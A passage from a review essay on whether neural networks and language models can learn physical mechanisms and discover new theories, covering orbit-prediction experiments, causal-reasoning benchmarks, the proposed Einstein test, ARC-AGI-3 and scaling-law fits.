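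They then briefly retrained it to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the forces came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

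This comparison was somewhat unfair because a planet's path around a heavy star barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could not have worked out the full size of the force from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the network still produced a wrong formula.

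In a small test, three general-purpose language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The models had surely met Newton's law in their training text, so the poor results came from failing to recognise where it applied.

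### Changing the set-up instead of adding data

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributed much of the failure to how the orbit model had been set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins therefore started out unrelated, and the network had to learn from data which ones were close together. It never learned this well enough to measure the distances that the law of gravity depends on.

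In a simpler experiment with a single moving coordinate, Liu and colleagues measured how well a network recovered the true order of the bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² is the share of the variation in true position that the network's tokens capture, V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data cuts the share not captured by a little more than half, while doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. With 7,000 bins and a network as wide as the original, the gains from more data slowed markedly. Widening the network hardly helped, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

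The researchers next removed the bins and fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network robust to its own mistakes. It then predicted orbits better than the version with bins, whatever the amount of data. But it did so as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse, rather than by computing the force. A probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9).

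For the last change, they let the network see only the two most recent positions instead of 100. Under Newton's law, two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to compute the acceleration. The probe could now recover the force with an R² of about 0.999.

So the orbit model failed more because of its design than because of a lack of data. Fixing it took modest engineering ideas and no theory of intelligence. However, Liu and colleagues knew to try showing the network only two positions because Newton had already found the law. Aiming for better prediction would not have led them to that choice. The network that saw many positions forecast more accurately than the one that learned Newton's law, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This case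 is a problem for the hope that lower prediction error will eventually yield an explanation.

The result was also narrower than Newton's law, because all the simulated stars had the same mass and the acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position. The evidence comes from a probe, a method Vafa and colleagues distrust.

Results from models that generate video are more encouraging. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that these models make objects fall too slowly. Retraining one of them on just 100 artificial examples brought the gravity in its videos close to Earth's and improved its predictions for 361 real videos. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models on a swinging pendulum. Five reproduced a correction that made up only 0.74% of the pendulum's squared displacement, provided they were first given two seconds of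 motion. Models can evidently learn a mechanism through ordinary training even when it contributes very little to the training signal.

### Questions about cause and effect

Frontier language models are too large and too closely guarded for most experiments of this kind, so researchers mostly test them with questions. CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, has about 10,000 problems that supply the causal diagram and all the necessary probabilities. The best models of that time made systematic errors on questions about interventions and counterfactuals. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extended such testing to 28 models, all now obsolete. More recent studies suggest that a model's answer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

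Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro six stories about companies that had adopted AI. Each story contained a correlation but too little evidence to establish a cause. The models pointed this out in 92 to 100% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7 to 18% when asked for practical advice. A single follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored this caution in 71 to 100% of cases. The follow-up strongly hints at what is wrong, but a model without the relevant knowledge could not have used the hint. An agent working alone would need to think of this check itself, or have an engineer build it in.

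A model can score low on causal questions because of how it tends to answer, not only because it lacks a grasp of causes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports an example from tests using 454 short cases. On claims about what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 20% of the false ones, while the much older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. But GPT-5.2 had answered "conditional" 92% of the time, so its lower score does not by itself show that it reasons worse about causes. Chang added a checker that did not know the correct answers and sent back any verdict that did not follow from the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.2 then hedged less and judged more accurately. GPT-3.5 did not improve in this way, because it could not produce coherent reasoning to check.

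Models may also lack the facts that a causal estimate needs. Plečko and colleagues tested what models know about the American population, scoring each of 169 tasks from 0, for no better than an uninformed guess, to 100, for a match with the survey data. If 30% of a group has some condition and the uninformed guess is 50%, a model that answers 40% halves the error and scores about 50. The best openly available models averaged 41 on simple questions and 33 on questions that combined several characteristics, such as age, sex and income. On a selection of the harder questions, always giving the average for the whole population would have scored 46. This comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the average came from the survey itself, whereas the models had to recall it.

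GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 tasks, and still scored zero on all of them after the researchers gave it web access. It is an old model, but the result shows that a model with access to statistics does not necessarily use them.

Such gaps undermine estimates of the size of an intervention's effect, such as how many more patients would survive if everyone took a drug. They matter less for the direction of an effect, since a model can learn that smoking causes cancer without learning how many 45-year-olds smoke.

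### What small models show about scale

The clearest failures come from very small networks. The 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as the orbit model. A failure in a small network proves that excellent prediction does not guarantee a correct mechanism, but it does not prove that a larger network would fail in the same way. The advantage of small networks is that researchers can control the training data. They know everything the orbit model was trained on, whereas a frontier model that states Newton's law may be repeating it from its training data.

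A trend across sizes would be better evidence about scale, and Xun has the start of one. Xun also tested a version of the model with 930 million weights, 36 times as many. It still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds when it saw mixed records, compared with 3 of 50 when it saw only experiments. But it was also worse than the small model at the task the small one had handled well, getting 14 of 50 directions right instead of 41. Xun had trained the larger model for the same number of steps with smaller adjustments to the weights, so it may have needed more training. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the model was trained.

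The kind of data added also matters. Newton's and Kepler's laws predict the same path for a planet circling a lone star, so training a network on such orbits does not favor Newton's laws over Kepler's, even with a billion more examples. Data on rockets firing their engines, or on planets passing close to a second star, would favor Newton's, because those paths are not simple ellipses but the force law still covers them. Similarly, networks trained only to predict legal Othello moves learned roughly as much about the board as legal moves require. These experiments are good evidence against expecting networks to learn mechanisms from more of the same data. However, frontier developers also add new kinds of data and tasks as they scale, which these small studies did not test.

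## Tests of whether AI systems can form new theories

A frontier model's training data may include almost every published theory. To test whether an AI system can form a theory of its own, researchers therefore need a theory that its training data could not have included. They have trained models only on old text, invented worlds with unfamiliar laws, and built games without instructions.

### The Einstein test

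At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravitation that Einstein completed in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he expects a system to pass within the next decade. He would count such a system as general AI, which he defines as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can" (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*).

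According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the Einstein test demands far more than general human intelligence, because Einstein was an exception. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, a weakness it shares with Deutsch's quantum-gravity test.

### Why Newton's theory left so little to learn from

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, thinks today's language models would fail. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces their consequences, and compares these with experience. Zahavy describes the steps using terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished deduction, induction, and abduction. Abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising.

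Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that he also thinks they can do an ordinary kind of abduction, choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

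General relativity is his main example because Newton's theory was already so accurate. Newton's theory treats an object's weight as exactly proportional to its resistance to being pushed, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted. In a century Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times, or some 538 million arcseconds, so the error was less than one part in ten million. A network trained to reduce its prediction error would have gained almost nothing from a better theory.

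Astronomers had also proposed an easy way to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory, which was that an undiscovered planet close to the Sun, called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Zahavy expects that a machine looking for the shortest description of the data would have added Vulcan too, because curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

Einstein started from a conflict between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at a distance, while electricity and magnetism work through fields. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see released objects drop to the floor as if they had weight. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes this step depended on bodily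 experience of falling and weight, which a language model lacks. He suggests giving AI a world model, a simulated environment in which it can act, so that it could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

Zahavy grants that AI could do much of the later work of forming a theory. He thinks a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might also have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann almost had the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging.

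### Problems with Zahavy's argument

Newton's predictions were off by so little that training on astronomical data alone would probably not have led to general relativity. But the conflict between theories was large, and Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the scientific literature could find it, much as a programmer finds a bug. A system that looks for contradictions and tests ways to resolve them can start without an error in its predictions.

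*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) supports part of Zahavy's case. It examines eight concepts that physicists introduced while developing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. A method that requires a measurement to justify every new concept accounts for only two of them. Four others were justified by a theorem, and the experiments came years or decades later. Physicists argued for the Higgs boson, for example, partly because the calculated probabilities of certain collisions would stop making sense without it. So new concepts can arise without an error in the data. But the need for those concepts came from mathematics, where Zahavy considers AI strong, and not from physical sensation.

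Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give a further counterexample to the need for a body. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

E = h × ν

where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Nobody can feel such units. Balani and Panda also claim that Planck had no dataset that pointed to his idea, which is misleading. Physicists in Berlin had measured the spectrum of hot bodies in detail, and Planck found a formula that fitted their results before he found a way to derive it.

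In reply to Zahavy, Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations of general relativity by a mostly deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that bodily intuition isn't the only way to reach the theory, although a model limited to what was known in 1911 could not have used quantum field theory, which did not yet exist. Farmer, also replying to Zahavy, suggests that Einstein's insight may have been recognizing that inertial mass and gravitational mass, two quantities physicists already had, are the same. Comparing two formal descriptions in this way doesn't obviously require a body either.

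Balani and Panda think AI systems need a physical penalty for being wrong to be able to form new theories. They cite results in which models' outputs stayed about equally uncertain as the tasks became harder, even though accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. That is a weakness in a system that has to notice its own failures. But a program that tests a model's theories and discards the bad ones penalizes errors in practice, and Balani and Panda do not establish that the penalty has to be thermodynamic.

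Hassabis's test also does not fit Zahavy's argument well. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so training data running up to 1911 could include it. The test would then leave out much of the step that Zahavy considers impossible for a machine and mainly test the work he thinks a machine could do. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

### Models trained only on old text

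Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model with 3.3 billion weights on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

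In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin on text from the web, using the same design and amount of compute. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Talkie did about as well as the twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

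Talkie could write a few simple Python programs after seeing examples, although its training text contained nothing about digital computers. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. Performance improved slowly with model size.

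These models are far too weak for their failures to show what language models in general cannot do. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as Talkie. A model of Hla's with a slightly later cutoff trained on only about 40 billion, according to its page, *GPT-1905* (mhla). Nobody would expect a modern model with so little training to invent a theory of gravity. The text is also of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie's text is also mainly English, whereas Einstein and Planck published mostly in German.

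Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far behind current systems. Reinforcement learning could close some of the gap, because developers can train a model on mathematics problems without more historical text. But they would have to keep ideas that are newer than the text out of the problems and the grading.

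Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Some old books have modern introductions, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable each description is under a given model. Improbability should rise for events after the model's cutoff, and it did for models of this kind. This test can reveal widespread leakage, but it could miss a single modern footnote about relativity, which could spoil an Einstein test.

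### The same episodes with the names removed

Another way to check for memorised answers is to disguise them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave a model with 20 billion weights two explanations for a scientific puzzle and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. For instance, distant exploding stars might look dimmer than expected because the universe's expansion is speeding up or because dust blocks their light. The researchers used three historical episodes and two invented ones. They then replaced all the names with neutral labels and ran the test both with and without statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

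| Episode | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating expansion or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model got the relativity episode right even when it was disguised, apparently because it recognised the expression 1/√(1 − v²). Excluding that episode, it scored 17 out of 48 (35%) on the disguised versions with statistics, where guessing would give 50%.

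The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the episodes instead of judging them. This conclusion fits the historical cases but not the made-up ones, where the model had no history to recall and still did much better with the names. Names also tell a reader what a quantity is, so removing them may have made the puzzles harder to understand. The model is small by current standards, and choosing between two explanations is easier than inventing one.

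Another of their experiments did require invention. A language model had to propose a term for a pattern, 0.4 × sin(3x), that an existing formula had missed. In three runs it suggested terms such as sin(πx) and sin(3.7x) but never sin(3x). The checking program easily identified the right term when the researchers supplied it, so the weak point was the model's guessing. However, an ordinary numerical search over frequencies would have found the answer, and an agent that could write and run code could have run one.

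### Worlds with different laws

Researchers can also avoid memorised answers by setting problems in imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three such worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's physics. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

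Each trial began with 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, without modern physics terms. The model had to work out rules that explained them, restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to use, and predict what would happen in new situations. It then reviewed its work for mistakes. Each stage ran in a new session that received only the text from the earlier stages. Two language models judged the results, and a person settled large disagreements. A trial passed only if the rules, the restatement and the predictions were all good enough.

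The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. For example, if someone in the F = mv world pushes a cart with a constant force for twice as long as before, the cart moves at a steady speed and goes twice as far. Under real physics without friction, it would keep speeding up and go four times as far. A model that answers "four times" is right that the distance increases but is using the wrong law.

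The models also reviewed their work badly, reporting no errors in at least two thirds of the trials that contained an earlier one. Such a model can make conjectures but needs something else to criticise them. The slips into ordinary physics resemble Xun's results, where a habit from training also overrode the evidence the model was given.

Zhang's models could not run experiments and had to rely on the observations they received. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built an AI scientist called Albert that can run them. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes how Albert worked in five virtual laboratories, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal inference, each with hidden laws very unlike Earth's. Albert divides the work among several agents. One makes initial observations, another proposes hypotheses, a third operates the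 instruments, and others manage the project and keep notes.

ARIA found that frontier models had become much better at this over the previous six months, though unevenly across models and subjects. The announcement gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how often Albert found the right laws or how close it came when it failed. ARIA also tried four versions of Albert on a separate task, mixing 40 base compounds into the best possible alloy while paying for each experiment. The versions ranged from one that made simple use of tools to one that wrote its own optimisation programs and kept a long-term memory of strategies, but the extra software gave almost no automatic benefit.

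### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measure how well a system solves problems it has not seen before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to guess the rule and apply it to a new grid. Zahavy accepts that solving these puzzles requires a leap to the most plausible explanation, though not physical imagination. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026.

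ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a coloured grid and can take certain actions, but nobody explains what they do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that tries everything at random scores very low.

This makes ARC-AGI-3 a test of intervention as well as observation. Suppose a door opens just as the player's piece crosses a yellow tile and a counter reaches ten. Either event might have opened the door, and watching the same sequence again would not show which one did. The player can find out by crossing the tile early, or by letting the counter reach ten while staying off the tile. As with the two coins, the player sets one variable while leaving the other alone.

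*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, and Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

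Changing the surrounding software added about 30 percentage points to Astra's score with the same model, though ARIA's results with alloys show that such changes don't always help. Most of the rise from under 1% to between 70 and 79% must have come from better models, because those scores all used the standard set-up.

It is much harder to say why the models improved, because new ones can differ from old ones in size, training data, reinforcement learning and inference compute. Developers may also have trained the new models on similar games, which would make the test more familiar. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of them.

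A sudden rise in test scores does not require a sudden new ability. If winning a game takes 50 correct decisions in a row, a player that gets each one right 90% of the time will win about 0.5% of games. At 99%, it will win about 61%. A steady fall in errors, from scale or better training, can therefore look like a breakthrough.

Whatever the mix of causes, the models went from almost complete failure to high scores within eight months, and their developers achieved this without a theory of how minds create explanations. This is evidence against the view that researchers need such a theory before they can build AI systems that learn unfamiliar rules by experiment.

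### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, looked for a source of LLMs' capacity for discovery in their training data. They focused on monofacts, facts that appear in the data exactly once. The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list. Similarly, a high share of monofacts suggests that the data is missing many true facts.

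A model that gives these missing facts some probability can discover them, but it will also produce plausible falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the set of plausible unseen statements the frontier. If the model's probabilities match the data well and the dataset is large, the chance D that it states a new truth from the frontier satisfies approximately

α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ D ≤ β × μ

Here μ is the share of monofacts, α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a statement on the frontier is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, D lies between 1% and 10%. If one in ten of the model's statements on the frontier is true, the model makes nine false statements there for every discovery.

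The researchers tested this by training two open models on datasets with different shares of monofacts. One task was to propose the formulas of materials that first appeared in a database after the models' training data ended. The other was to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would give it a specified pattern of activity. Both models made more discoveries on both tasks when the share of monofacts was higher. This held when the number of distinct chemical systems in the training data stayed the same, so variety alone did not explain the effect. False proposals also rose with the share of monofacts in a test on materials from the same database snapshot as the training data.

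Training on the same data three or five times removed the relationship, so repeating old text may not make up for the shortage of it. Genomics data also did not help with materials unless the model had trained on materials data as well.

The study gives some support to the view that discovery depends on data, since changing only the data changed how much the models found. But the discoveries were new items of a familiar kind, such as one more chemical formula. The formula for D also requires a frontier that is defined in advance. A new theory may change which statements are plausible, and we cannot tell from counting monofacts whether a model could produce such a theory.

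### What a pass or a failure would show

If familiar methods produced a model that discovered general relativity with no trace of later physics in its training data, that would be very strong evidence that those methods can produce explanatory knowledge. A failure would be more informative if the same model had already made smaller discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models like Talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 patent. If larger models trained on old text arrived at more of these inventions but never at a theory that needed new concepts, Zahavy's argument would be much stronger.

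Passing a test in a world with altered laws would show that a system can infer rules and apply them despite habits it learned in training. It would not show that the system can invent new concepts, because people wrote the laws and usually built them from familiar quantities such as force and speed. A model that finds the right law but sometimes calculates with the old one may only need practice or a better checker, but one that cannot propose any law consistent with the observations has a deeper problem.

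High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that current models can learn cause and effect by acting, at least in small worlds that respond at once. Scientists, by contrast, often have to decide what to measure first. The low scores of March 2026 could have seemed to reveal a basic limit, but scores rose within months. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of a missing theory if it persists as models improve.

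## Measured returns to data and compute

Researchers who attribute AI progress to scale had long expected gains like those on ARC-AGI-3. They first argued from AI's history, and since 2020 they have supported that argument with formulas fitted to hundreds of training runs.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge by a large margin. He traces the pattern to the falling price of computation. During a research project of a few years, available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. The gains from this approach level off while computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can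 use the extra power performs better.

Most computer-chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The system that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search instead, and many of them objected that this was not how people played. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more calculation. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image.

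Someone had to think of convolution, self-play and the statistical models of speech, so Sutton's history is evidence that the ideas that last are those that turn extra computing power into better results. However, he chose cases that fit his argument. A fair count would also include general methods that had plenty of computing power and still failed.

Sutton, like Deutsch, wants machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". But Sutton thinks scaling search and learning can produce them, whereas Deutsch thinks a breakthrough in philosophy has to come first.

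### Sutton's case against language models

Six years later, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton used his lesson to criticize language models. He grants that they use massive computation, but says they also absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge from text that people wrote. Adding more of this knowledge improves them, much as it once improved chess programs. He expects them to reach the limits of internet text and be overtaken by systems that learn from experience, by pursuing a goal and seeing what happens.

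Patel replied that most future compute may well go into learning from experience that starts from a language model. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle. He said that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though he called his explanation of why speculative. The history of Go programs supports both views. AlphaGo started from human games and still became better than any person, while its successor AlphaZero learned without them and beats AlphaGo every time.

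Sutton doubts that a system trained to predict what people would say can predict what will happen in the world, and robotics has since provided a small test of this. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 got better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. The bitter lesson predicts that general systems will overtake specialised ones, but this general system descends from the language models Sutton had called the wrong place to start.

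Sutton, the best-known advocate of scale, also thinks that an idea is missing and that scaling up present methods will not be enough. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but does nothing to favour solutions that carry over to new ones. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did.

### The scaling hypothesis

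In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2 and much the same design. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability its designers had not built in. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), took this as support for an old and unpopular view, that intelligence consists of simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on an enormous scale.

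The essay argues that predicting text might lead to general AI because the last small improvements in prediction require the most understanding. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to around 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People need only roughly 0.7 bits. Much of the gap between a good model and a person comes from rare passages where the next word depends on, say, whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character has already died. Getting every "he" and "she" right would save less than 0.02 bits per character, yet readers notice a single mistake.

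Gwern admits that the argument had always felt like a magic trick. Even if a perfect predictor would have to understand the text, training might never produce one, because that might take more text than exists. Near-perfect prediction may not require understanding either, since the transformer trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. The essay offers a possible answer, that varied data makes shortcuts fail. A network can memorise thousands of sums, but after it has seen enough different ones, doing the arithmetic takes less room than storing the answers. If so, the variety of data matters as well as the quantity, which agrees with the experiments on orbits and Othello.

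### The mathematics of scaling

Researchers measure a language model's error, or loss, as the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how it changes with scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the authors. When nothing else held the model back, the error L followed a power law in compute C:

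L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and so does the next factor of ten. At a fixed number of weights, the model's shape mattered very little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely moved the error.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mainly for bigger models, recommending 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much text for a tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier study had used the same schedule for adjusting the weights in every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with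 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on nearly every test than Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights that was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute budget.

They also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can foresee every word. The second term is the error added by using a finite network, and the third is the error added by training on finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

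For Chinchilla, the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Halving the last two terms, which its developers could influence, would take 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many weights and 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much text. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, this would take about 90 times the compute. The error would fall to 1.81, and the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%. A perfect predictor would reach only about 18%.

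The fitted values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original program had stopped before it found the best fit, and the original paper added to the error by rounding one exponent. The reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

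| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for weights (a) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data (b) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Compute needed to halve both other terms | about 90 times | about 49 times |
| Chinchilla's error before and after halving | 1.94 → 1.81 | 1.97 → 1.90 |

With the corrected values, each halving takes less compute but brings a smaller gain. The original values also implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The corrected values give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that training with about 20 tokens per weight holds up well as practical advice. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for reducing training error on a fixed training budget.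 Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run.

These formulas describe past runs well, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model because its slope can differ from one setting to another. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the usual fitting procedure starts from a grid of guesses whose limits are entirely heuristic. Extrapolation may be safe over a factor of ten but not over a factor of a million.

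### What a lower error is worth

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out that people who cite the scaling hypothesis often make two claims at once. The technical claim is that error falls as a power law when compute increases, which anyone can test and a flattening curve would refute. The claim about intelligence is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this the interesting claim, but say that nobody can refute it while its supporters also insist that the new abilities are unpredictable, because a model that gains none this year might always gain one next year. Popper likewise objected that Adler's psychological theory could not be refuted.

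Gwern writes "I don't know" about what a further drop in error would bring, and adds that as far as he knows nobody else does either. He estimates that GPT-3 had roughly half of GPT-2's error, 1.73 against 3.3, but he appears to have mixed two units. In the same unit GPT-2's figure is about 2.3, so the error fell by only a quarter. Error also corresponds only loosely to ability. The original formula gives Chinchilla an error of 1.94 and Gopher 1.99, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects.

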